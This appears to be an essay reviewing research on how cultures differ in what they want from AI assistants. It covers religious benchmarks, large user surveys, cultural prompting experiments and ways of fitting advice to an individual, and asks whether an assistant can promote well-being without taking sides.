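In JaleesBench, judges rate how they think advice affects a believer's character. In one dilemma, a user wants to cut off a constantly critical mother and quotes an online speaker who says Islam allows it. GPT-5.5 wrote the message cutting her off and got the lowest rating. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, acknowledged the user's pain but declined to write the message, and got the highest.

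The benchmark also treats a request to "skip the religious stuff" as pressure that a good assistant should resist. A practising Muslim asked for practical advice on hair extensions without the religious angle, and a model that gave it got the lowest rating. Many people would say the model respected her wishes. Kadous and Olsen say that scholars still need to review the scenarios before anyone uses the scores to say what assistants ought to do. The two judges gave the same rating 66% of the time.

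Other Islamic benchmarks test knowledge or stated values. IslamicMMLU has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, the Prophet's sayings and Islamic law. IslamTrust compares models' positions with principles that Sunni Muslims broadly agree on, and the best model matched 66.5% of them. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) uses value dilemmas based on Indonesia's state philosophy, which includes belief in one God, national unity and social justice.

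Kadous and Olsen hope to extend their method to other religions, starting each time from an authoritative collection of teachings on virtue. This would be harder for Hinduism, which has many authoritative texts but no single agreed collection.

ImpactBench, a secular benchmark, launched in October 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour. AI judges applied them to 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the AI judge. Secular measures also favour some values. ImpactBench, for example, counts users' agency as part of flourishing.

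### Who built them

Gloo directed the Flourishing AI Benchmark and sells the kind of product that does well on the benchmark's Christian version. Gloo's models, which it tuned on Christian material, scored 72 to 85 on faith in December 2025, when no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above 60. Contributors came from Biblica, a Bible publisher, and the WinShape Foundation, a Christian charity. Harvard earns licence revenue from Gloo.

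JaleesBench has a similar link to Ansari, the assistant that scored highest when models knew nothing about the user. A paper about *Ansari* (2026) calls the benchmark "companion work". The study of religious omission came from Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) (America Magazine, 2026). The B. H. Roberts Foundation and the Simmons Research Endowment funded the study.

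These interests make it important that outsiders can check the results, but they don't make the results wrong. Kadous and Olsen have published their scenarios, the models' answers and the judges' verdicts. Gloo has published its first scoring standard and sample questions, but not the full question set or the models' answers.

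## What people in different countries want from AI assistants

Benchmark designers decide for themselves what good help looks like, but other researchers have asked people what they want AI to do for them and compared the answers across cultures.

### Controlling AI or connecting with it

Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford, including Jeanne Tsai and Hazel Markus, framed the question in its current form in 2024. According to *How culture shapes what people want*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they started from the distinction between independent and interdependent views of the self. They expected people with an independent view to want AI to be a tool under their control, and thought those with an interdependent view might be happier with AI that has feelings, acts spontaneously and takes part in social life.

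Ge and colleagues ran two online surveys about people's ideal AI. Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it, while African Americans resembled each group in some respects. The researchers called this evidence preliminary. People can also easily imagine an ideal AI without drawbacks, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they treat the assistants they have.

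### What Claude users hoped for

A much larger project asked people who already used an assistant. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the AI interviewer put a set list of questions to everyone and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. To learn about hopes, it asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category:

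| Main hope | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Better and more meaningful work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, emotional well-being, health, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, chores of planning, help with focus |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
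| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Curing disease, reducing poverty |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | New skills and knowledge |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, films or books |

The percentages make these categories look more distinct than they are. Many people began by talking about productivity, then named a different goal when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. One office worker in Colombia valued finishing her tasks faster because it had let her cook with her mother. So someone who wants help with email could be counted under professional excellence or time freedom, depending on how long the interview lasts.

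### How hopes varied by region

East Asians were the most likely to hope for personal transformation (19%) and for financial independence (15%). Anthropic's researchers noticed that East Asians often connected money with duties to their family, so the hope for financial independence may be less individualist than it sounds. One Korean user wanted it for their parents' retirement. The researchers don't say how many people gave such reasons, or how often people elsewhere did.

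Personal transformation is also hard to interpret because it includes self-understanding, therapy, physical health and romance with an AI. The East Asian figure could reflect a tradition of self-improvement, a shortage of therapists or a greater wish for AI companionship.

People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely than people elsewhere to hope AI would help them with entrepreneurship. They described it as a way to start a business when they couldn't get investors or staff. An entrepreneur in Uganda said it was very difficult for Africans to raise funds. Learning was the main hope of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, though fewer than 1,000 of the interviewees were from Central Asia. People in North America and Oceania were especially likely to want help managing their lives, and spoke of having too much to keep track of.

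Most of these differences follow people's circumstances at least as closely as their ideas of a good life. A Ugandan who can't get a bank loan and an American who is too busy could both ultimately want more time with their children. The differences are also modest. Even in East Asia, 81% of people had a main hope other than personal transformation.

Fears about AI also varied by region. Among Western Europeans, 17% worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% of East Asians. East Asians were slightly more likely than the average user to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves (18% against 16%) and about losing meaning (13% against 12%).

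### What the interviews can't show

Everyone in the study used Claude and was willing to talk to an AI about their life. Malte Kirchner also notes that the interviewees were all Claude users in *AI Use*, an article for the German technology site Heise, but adds that users at least know what they are talking about. About half of the interviewees lived in North America, Western Europe or Oceania. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian interviewees were probably mostly Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese.

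The interviewer introduced itself as an AI from Anthropic, according to a participant's transcript in *Anthropic research subject #80,508*, which may have made some people politer about AI. The interviewer also asked about people's hopes before asking whether AI could develop in ways that went against them. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to focus on the positive. Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, so any bias in the model could affect both. Someone who wanted to provide for their parents might have been counted differently if there had been a category for family duty.

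Question wording matters as much as the sample. Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans to rank their hopes for AI, and 48% put curing diseases in their top three. Only 9.4% of Claude users named a change to society as their main hope, but the magic-wand question they answered was about what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer.

### Emotional support in seven countries

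In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries in November 2025 and asked whether they had used AI for emotional support, including managing stress and personal reflection. The share who said yes ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom.

The national figures are poor estimates, however. The researchers aimed for 200 people per country and ended up with 184 to 200 *users* in each, alongside anywhere from 128 to 750 non-users. Apparently the survey company kept recruiting until it had enough users, so the rates depend on whom it invited. Nearly half of the British sample was aged 25 to 34, the age group that uses AI most for this purpose. The last column, worked out from the paper's counts, compares only people of that age:

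| Country | Adoption, all ages | Share of sample aged 25–34 | Adoption, ages 25–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59% | 45% | 84% |
| Spain | 49% | 18% | 72% |
| United States | 31% | 13% | 55% |
| Italy | 29% | 13% | 61% |
| Germany | 25% | 9% | 57% |
| Netherlands | 21% | 9% | 52% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 53% |

Within this age group, five of the seven countries fall between 52% and 61%. The United Kingdom and Spain still stand out, but each figure comes from only 69 to 140 people.

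Religious and better-off people were more likely to use AI for support. About 24% of people with no religion used it, compared with 31% of Christians and 52% of the 161 Muslims. About 17% of people who placed themselves on the bottom three rungs of a 10-rung ladder of social standing were users, compared with 52% of those on the top two. These figures don't adjust for age or country.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues did adjust for both when they analysed how much users trusted AI, how useful they found it and how willing they were to keep using it. Believers were still more positive than non-believers, with no clear difference between Christians and Muslims. People at the top of the ladder were more positive than those in the middle, and married people were more positive than single people. So the most positive users were not mainly people without money, a partner or a congregation, even though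 users rated low cost as one of AI's main benefits.

British and American users were more positive than continental Europeans, and the Dutch were the most sceptical. But country accounted for only 4 to 6% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The researchers suggest that assistants may work better in English. They also warn that differences in how people from each country use rating scales could explain part of the gap.

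Other estimates of adoption differ widely because they cover different people and different kinds of help. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England used chatbots this way. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) puts the figure at nearly a third of adults who use generative AI. Opinion also depends on whom researchers ask. American users in the seven-country survey rated the benefits at 4.2 out of 5, but *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental-health support than think they help.

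### AI as company

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies in which Dunigan Folk and colleagues asked people to imagine using AI. Among 675 students in Canada, those of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable than those of European descent with the idea of other people bonding with a chatbot. East Asian students born abroad expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born in Canada did, which fits the idea that people learn these attitudes from the society around them. Among 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States, the Chinese and Japanese were more positive than the Americans.

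Folk and colleagues think these differences arise partly because East Asians more readily see human qualities in technology, a tendency they connect with religious traditions in which objects and places can have spirits. However, Chinese participants scored higher than Japanese participants on this tendency, although Japan has the better-known animist tradition, Shinto. Familiarity may also contribute, since social chatbots have had millions of users in East Asia, but exposure to technology did not fully account for the differences.

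*Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. In the sub-Saharan African group, 62.5% of people said they would use an AI companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic group. People in Arab, South Asian and Confucian Asian countries were also more willing than Americans and Britons to let AI act as a teacher, doctor, adviser or companion.

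*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same survey, reports that the data were collected in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It also reports that the survey asked whether people would use "an AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like a personal assistant than a friend. Lonely people were hardly more likely than others to agree, which suggests that many respondents weren't thinking about companionship.

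The two papers also report different numbers. Yankouskaya and colleagues count everyone who agreed even somewhat, and by that measure at least 50.8% of respondents in every country were willing to use a companion, so the Nordic figure of 32.9% must come from a different calculation. Some of the regional pattern could also come from a habit of agreeing with statements, since all four statements began with "I would" and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. The researchers could not establish measurement invariance and call the differences promising patterns, not firm evidence about culture.

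### Choosing what to measure

What people want from AI can differ from what it does for them. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of the same people in September, and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. The study's four measures were life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). They draw on self-determination theory, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？*, 2026).

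In March, 92% of surveyed Claude users gave positive answers about their capability, 85% about knowing their own mind and 60% about their relationships. About 70% said their lives were going well, close to the figure for the general public. Six months later, only the capability score had changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. The steepest fall was 0.27 points, in how people aged 18 to 24 rated whether they were building new skills. Heavier Claude users did not show a larger fall, but there was no comparison group without AI, and more than two-thirds of the original participants did not answer again.

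How people used AI was more closely related to well-being than how much they used it. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), published on another Chinese site, Huxiu, reports that people who used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use scored higher on all four measures, with the strongest link to self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36). The scales for self-knowledge and deliberate use overlap, since people who believe they understand their own decisions will probably also say that they use AI on purpose. European Americans in the Stanford surveys also particularly wanted to be in control. Users who value AI as company may see less need for control.

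Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person, and reported asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. These changes occurred although 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Anthropic found no significant change in relationships among people who kept using Claude, but that study couldn't show what would have happened if they had stopped.

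Anthropic's four measures fit an independent view of the self best. Capability and self-knowledge describe the person herself, and the relationship measure covers how connected she feels to others. If the woman with the job offer asks Claude for advice and stays with her parents, her relationships score might rise and her capability score might fall. Neither score would show whether her parents were content, which is central to interdependent happiness. The measures also leave out calm, duty, faith and character. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) uses the Harvard index to assess AI's influence on 1,025 Americans, so it includes character and health.

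Life satisfaction ratings partly fill these gaps. The Korean user who hoped to pay for their parents' retirement could give a higher rating once they had the money, though Anthropic would not know why.

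## Ways of fitting an assistant's help to a person's culture

An assistant that knows nothing about a user has to guess what she cares about, but developers can reduce the guessing in several ways. The assistant can answer in her language, follow an instruction that names her country, or run on a model trained with local text or local people's ratings. It can also learn from her earlier conversations, ask her questions, or set out several views and leave the choice to her. Only her earlier conversations and her answers give it information about her as an individual, rather than about a group. For comparison, suppose the woman with the job offer is Korean and her parents live in Busan.

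### Answering in the user's language

Assistants already reply in whatever language a user writes in, so fitting replies to her culture through language takes no extra effort on her part. When she writes in Korean, the model draws more on what it learned from Korean text. Its reply will use Korean forms of politeness, and it might also be closer to what a Korean friend would say.

In most tests, changing only the language has little effect on a model's values. Jeripity Venkata found that naming a country mattered more, and *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that changing the language generally made no significant difference. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6,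 to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. The models' estimates of which societies were stricter correlated with survey answers at only 0.23 to 0.33. In a smaller test, asking in the local language raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.12.

People from many cultures can also share a language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between their answers, in English or in Arabic. And if the woman writes in English because she uses it at work, the assistant can infer almost nothing about her culture from her language.

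### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means telling an assistant to answer as, or for, someone from a named culture. It takes one sentence, which the user can type or a developer can put in the assistant's hidden instructions.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used a 24-question survey from Hofstede's research programme, with questions on topics such as bosses, job security and company rules. Each model answered it 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. They turned the answers into scores on Hofstede's six dimensions and added up the differences from each country's real scores, so a total of 60 means an average difference of 10 points per dimension.

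When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming the country reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven models, though often only slightly, and increased it for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24% (the paper gives 31% because it divides by the smaller figure). Across all the models, prompting reduced the distance by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model prompted to be French was closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West. French scores are also unusual for a Western country, with more acceptance of hierarchy, so a generic Western answer doesn't match them.

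Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. With no cue in the prompt, the average distance between the models' answers and people's was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced that distance. The survey covers little of what makes a life good, the wording of the prompt also affects the results, and 50 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 50 people.

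| Model | Local language only | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How would someone from X answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

"I am from X", the wording closest to what a real user would type, had less effect than asking for a prediction, though for Claude the difference was negligible. The distance from a country's answers could not have reached zero, because the researchers compared one model answer with their whole spread. The models improved most on religion, where national differences are well known, and least on matters such as trust in institutions. Eriksson and colleagues similarly found that their models were best at reproducing national differences over kissing and flirting,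 and that differences between societies were on average less than half as large in the models' answers as in the survey.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in most settings, prompts tuned by software brought models' answers closer to survey answers than hand-written prompts did. But if the woman says she is from South Korea, the assistant may well explain filial duty to her, even though she understands it better than the assistant does.

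### Native speakers and imitation native speakers

Developers sometimes tell a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, assuming that this gives the same advice as answering in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this assumption with 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. They translated the questions into 12 languages and used eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one condition, the model answered in one of the 12 languages and then translated its answer into English for scoring. In the second, it received the English question after an instruction such as "You are a native Korean speaker".

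The models also had to choose one of three courses of action. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority. Redirection meant addressing it less directly, such as by using a mediator or seeking a compromise, and disengagement meant reducing or pausing contact.

| Condition | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
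| English, as a "native speaker" | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Answering in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The persona shifted answers away from confrontation only about a third as much as the language did. Its written advice used more positive and friendly words, but it was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less helpful for planning what to do. When asked about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 answering in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, while GPT-5.5 playing a Korean in English suggested telling him to take responsibility.

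These patterns held when Won and Hu kept only the most accurate translations, and a second AI judge mostly agreed with the first about their direction. But no Korean speakers assessed the advice, so the study can't show which version is closer to what Koreans would say. The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum. If the woman in Busan asked in Korean, the assistant would probably be only slightly more likely to suggest that a relative speak to her parents first.

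### Training on local text and ratings

A developer can also build local knowledge into the model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites two studies in which training on text in a culture's main language made answers fit that culture better. A model trained on Korean text might give more informed answers about how families in Busan divide the care of a parent.

A model's national origin is a less reliable guide. *Understanding Cultural Alignment* found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries that built them, but Luther and Brown found that when no country was named, DeepSeek's models were further from China than from any other country tested. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports cases in which domestic models were much less accurate than foreign ones. Wedgwood and colleagues tested models built for Arabic,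 Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local survey answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, possibly because the local models were far smaller.

Developers can instead collect ratings from local users. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses conversations rated by people in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, to build a separate reward model for each country. Each model predicts which answers people in that country will prefer, and developers can use these predictions to guide training.

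Ratings are a noisy record of values, however. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for their ratings in the same collection, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy. Training on Chilean ratings might therefore teach a model mostly what Chileans find useful and clear. The answers people compare can also be too alike for them to express a preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that, for this reason, common training methods could not learn the variety of human preferences from standard data. The study collected 233,000 new comparisons in five countries using more varied answers.

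### When the custom and the person disagree

Language, country and local training all point an assistant towards what is usual in a place, but a particular person may want something else. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents 318,720 test cases built around this conflict. In one, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there often wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The customs came from two existing collections, GPT-4o wrote the competing preferences, and human reviewers found 96% of a sample of them plausible.

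The table shows the share of answers that allowed the preference, apparently for cases from the larger collection. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to balance cultural norms and personal preferences.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 33% | 34% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 14% | 13% |
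| OLMo 2 (7B) | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0% | 1% |

Asking for balance made little difference except with DeepSeek. The rates also depend on the cases. With the other collection, DeepSeek allowed the preference only 2% of the time and OLMo 21%. When both the guest and the host preferred to ignore the custom, five larger models still chose it in about 74% of cases.

The models' answers varied more with the country in the scenario than with anyone's age or gender. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian or Middle Eastern ones, with national averages from about 3% to 35%. They did so least often when both people came from the same country, presumably on the assumption that locals should comply.

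Adapting help to a user's country fails mainly when the assistant gives more weight to what most people there do than to what the user says she wants. A Pakistani who wants to depart from a custom then gets less support than an Australian who wants the same thing. Adaptation by country may also fit an assistant's users worse than it fits the population, since people who are content with a custom have little reason to ask about it.

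Following a custom is often sensible, and people often choose to. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in 63 situations where a custom conflicted with a personal preference. Brazilians chose the personal preference 42% of the time, South Africans 34%, and Indians, Britons and Americans 23 to 24%. People disagreed with each other most about situations set in their own country. Models were poor at recognising which situations divide people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

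Most of these models are small, and many of the customs concern low-stakes matters such as shoes, tips and table manners. Each case also offers only two options. The woman could take the job for two years, or ask her employer to let her work from Busan for part of the year.

### How often a guess from nationality is wrong

Country labels mislead partly because people in different countries have overlapping views. In a hypothetical survey, people rate from 0 to 10 how much weight parents' wishes should carry in a decision about work. The average is 5.5 in country A and 4.5 in country B, and answers in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. An assistant that adapts by country would assume that everyone in A puts parents first (above 5) and everyone in B puts work first (below 5). It would misjudge about 40% of the people in each country, compared with about 50% if it tossed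 a coin.

With 1,000 users in each country, three approaches compare as follows. The last row assumes that one person in ten gives a misleading answer.

| What the assistant does | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes everyone puts work first | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Goes by country | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Asks each person | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Guessing by country is better overall than treating everyone as an individualist. But in country A it corrects the guess for 600 people and makes it wrong for the 400 individualists, who already differ from most of their neighbours.

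The two countries' answers overlap by 80% here, and the error rate is half the overlap, or 40%. The same rule gives rough error rates for real surveys. In a comparison by Paul Hanel, described on the website Science Trends, British and Polish answers about the importance of security overlapped by 86%, so a guess from nationality would be wrong about 43% of the time. Hanel and colleagues found an average overlap of more than 90% between groups, which implies an error rate above 45%.

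Differences within a country can be nearly as large as differences between countries. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure of values, groups within a country, such as the old and the young, differed by 0.306 on average, and the countries differed by 0.354. Models playing members of these cultures varied less than the real people did. In nearly every culture, the models were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they themselves believed. An assistant prompted to think like a Korean might therefore tell the woman what her neighbours supposedly think, which she probably knows already.

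### Learning from the user

An assistant with memory can use what a person has told it. If the woman complained last month that her brother never visits, the assistant could ask whether he might share the care. This information is about her, so it avoids the problem of national averages, but the assistant can misread it.

*AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people see models' attempts to extract their values from casual conversation, quotes a model telling a user that they have become so good at reading others that they have "lost touch with" their own preferences. Someone with an interdependent view of the self might see this skill as maturity. If the model recorded it as a problem, its later advice would be based on that mistake.

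Values also shift with the subject. Yao and colleagues gave people a standard values questionnaire, then had them rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and justice, but gave self-direction much more weight on personal life choices. An assistant that has learned the woman's values from her messages about work may therefore misjudge what she values in family matters.

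Memory also requires stored conversations, which in her case would include her father's diagnosis and her mother's finances. Her parents never agreed to that.

### Asking the user

The assistant can ask about a person's values instead of inferring them. There seems to be no direct test of whether asking leads to better help across cultures than guessing, but there is indirect evidence. On the Islamic benchmark described earlier, models scored far higher when told that the user was a practising Muslim, which shows that a disclosed fact can improve an answer by that benchmark's standard.

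The questionnaire result suggests that an assistant should ask about the decision itself. It would help to ask the woman whether her parents want her to stay, who else could look after them, and which choice she could explain to them without shame. Asking whether she values tradition would reveal little. In the study by Yao and colleagues, people ranked values for a situation and then wrote an answer to it. An AI judge found that the answers fitted the ranked values 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because people wrote the answers to follow from the rankings.

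Questions can carry assumptions too. "What do you really want?" treats the decision as the user's alone, while "What does your family need?" hints that the user's wishes come second. Asking both would be fairer. Some people will give guarded answers, since it is hard to type that one's mother has become a burden. A person in a hurry may stop replying, so an assistant should ask only questions whose answers would change its advice.

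### Presenting several views

An assistant can also describe how different people would reason about the choice, so that users can recognise their own view without telling the assistant anything about themselves. It might tell the woman that some parents count a child's success abroad as their own, that some daughters would regret missing their parents' last healthy years, and that some families share care by having one child send money and another stay nearby.

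The assistant's list may be unbalanced or made up, however. Yao and colleagues point out that collections of reasonable views often include little evidence about which communities hold them, so the model could have invented a paragraph headed "the Korean view". Reasons matter as much as conclusions. In their data, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first because information should be accurate and the second because falsehoods threaten social order. Two daughters could both stay at home, one out of gratitude and the other to avoid gossip, and they would need different help afterwards.

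A list of perspectives also leaves the user to do all the weighing. Someone who has lain awake for three nights over a decision may want a recommendation, and more perspectives could make things worse.

### Matching the assistant's tone to the feelings people want

Two assistants can give the same advice in different tones. One might call the job an exciting chance, and the other might suggest that the woman take a quiet week to think. In the experiments with physicians, people responded better when the tone matched how they wanted to feel, but no one seems to have tested this directly with AI assistants. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment with AI in online travel planning, notes that researchers know little about how a chatbot's communication style affects users.

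The closest evidence concerns synthetic speech. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) adjusted how energetic and how pleasant a computer voice sounded when expressing each emotion. Participants who had tuned the voice themselves preferred their own version 76% of the time, without knowing which it was. Other participants compared a voice set to the average for their culture with the American-based original. The Chinese and Japanese groups preferred the culturally adjusted voice 65% of the time, and the Indonesian group preferred it 70% of the time. Individual tuning may therefore help more than using a cultural average, though different people judged the two. The study tested whether an emotion sounded right, not whether listeners wanted to feel it.

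Models may also misjudge how people in a given culture express emotion. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models play characters such as a Mexican who has just passed an exam and rate how strongly they would show each emotion. According to its full title, the models were misaligned with human norms. Another reason for caution is that the persona answers in Won and Hu's study sounded warmer but offered less practical help.

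Nationality would be a poor basis for choosing an assistant's tone. European Americans and East Asians differ so little in how much they value excitement that guessing from ancestry which side of the midpoint someone falls on would be wrong about 44% of the time. A proper test of matching tone to users would measure how each user wants to feel, randomly assign them a calm or an excited assistant, and check later whether a match improved their decisions as well as their ratings.

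### Who bears the cost of each method

| Method | What it needs | Typical error | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the user's language | The message itself | Treats all speakers of a language alike | Migrants, and speakers of languages with little text online |
| Cultural prompting | The user's country | Replaces the person with a national average | People who differ from their neighbours |
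| Local training | Local text or ratings, and money | Learns the taste of the majority or of the raters | The developer, and minorities in the country |
| Learning from the user | Stored conversations | Carries a conclusion from one part of life to another | The user and relatives, in lost privacy |
| Asking | A few honest answers | Leading questions, guarded replies | The user, in time and effort |
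| Presenting several views | Nothing about the user | An unbalanced or invented list | The user, who must do the weighing |

Developers have a reason to prefer cultural prompting, since they only have to write one sentence and the users affected by its errors may never notice them. Asking users, by contrast, gives all of them an extra question when only some benefit.

A person's country is much better evidence of their circumstances than of their values. Everyone in South Korea lives under the same care-insurance law, whatever they think about duty to parents, and visa rules don't depend on those views either. An assistant can therefore use the woman's country to find out what home care in Busan would cost and whether her parents could join her abroad. Deep adaptation, of the kind tried in mental-health programmes, can also help it decide what to ask. The woman would still need to tell it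 whether she wants to look after her parents herself, and whether they want that too.

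## Whether an assistant can promote well-being without taking sides

Suppose an assistant has asked the woman with the job offer everything it should. It knows what home care in Busan costs, what her parents hope for and what the job would mean to her. To recommend anything, it still has to give some of these more weight than others. A sceptic could argue that no assistant can do this fairly:

1. To promote someone's well-being, an assistant must act on some account of what well-being is.
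2. Accounts of well-being differ between cultures.
3. An assistant that people use everywhere must act on one of these accounts or on none of them.
4. Therefore it either imposes one culture's account on everyone else or doesn't promote well-being at all.

To promote well-being, an assistant needs some account of what is good for people, but that account can be very small. Explaining how to treat a burn relies only on the view that burns are bad for people, and most requests need no more than that. A fuller account matters when one good has to give way to another, or when the assistant decides what to mention. If a woman is deciding whether to move for a job, and the assistant lists the salary, the career prospects and the weather but leaves out her father's health, it has made a judgement about what matters.

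The second premise is also true, but it overstates the role of culture. Values vary far more within countries than between them. This makes the problem harder, because even an assistant built for a single street in Busan might have to serve a Presbyterian, a Buddhist and an atheist.

The argument is weakest where it moves from acting on an account of well-being to imposing one. A friend who thinks family comes first can say so and then help the woman pack without imposing that view on her. Imposing it would mean overriding her choice, giving advice without disclosing the view behind it, or leaving her no other adviser. The premises therefore show that an assistant needs a view, but not that it must impose that view on anyone. The worry remains, though, because an assistant's leaning reaches far more people than a friend's does, and they may not notice it.

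### Going by each person's own view

An assistant could adopt the user's account of a good life. Subjective theories of well-being support this, since they hold that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, such as what she wants or finds satisfying. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), equated well-being with authentic happiness. On his view, a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it, knows the relevant facts about it, and judges it by standards that are really her own. An assistant that followed Sumner could help a nun and an atheist equally well without deciding whether God exists.

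People's wishes adjust to what they have been allowed. The economist Amartya Sen called such wishes adaptive preferences. Nussbaum builds on his work in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), arguing that unjust conditions often shape what women want, so anyone who goes by current preferences favours the status quo. A daughter who has heard since childhood that her brother's career matters more may sincerely say that she doesn't want the job. An assistant that takes her at her word reinforces the effect of her upbringing.

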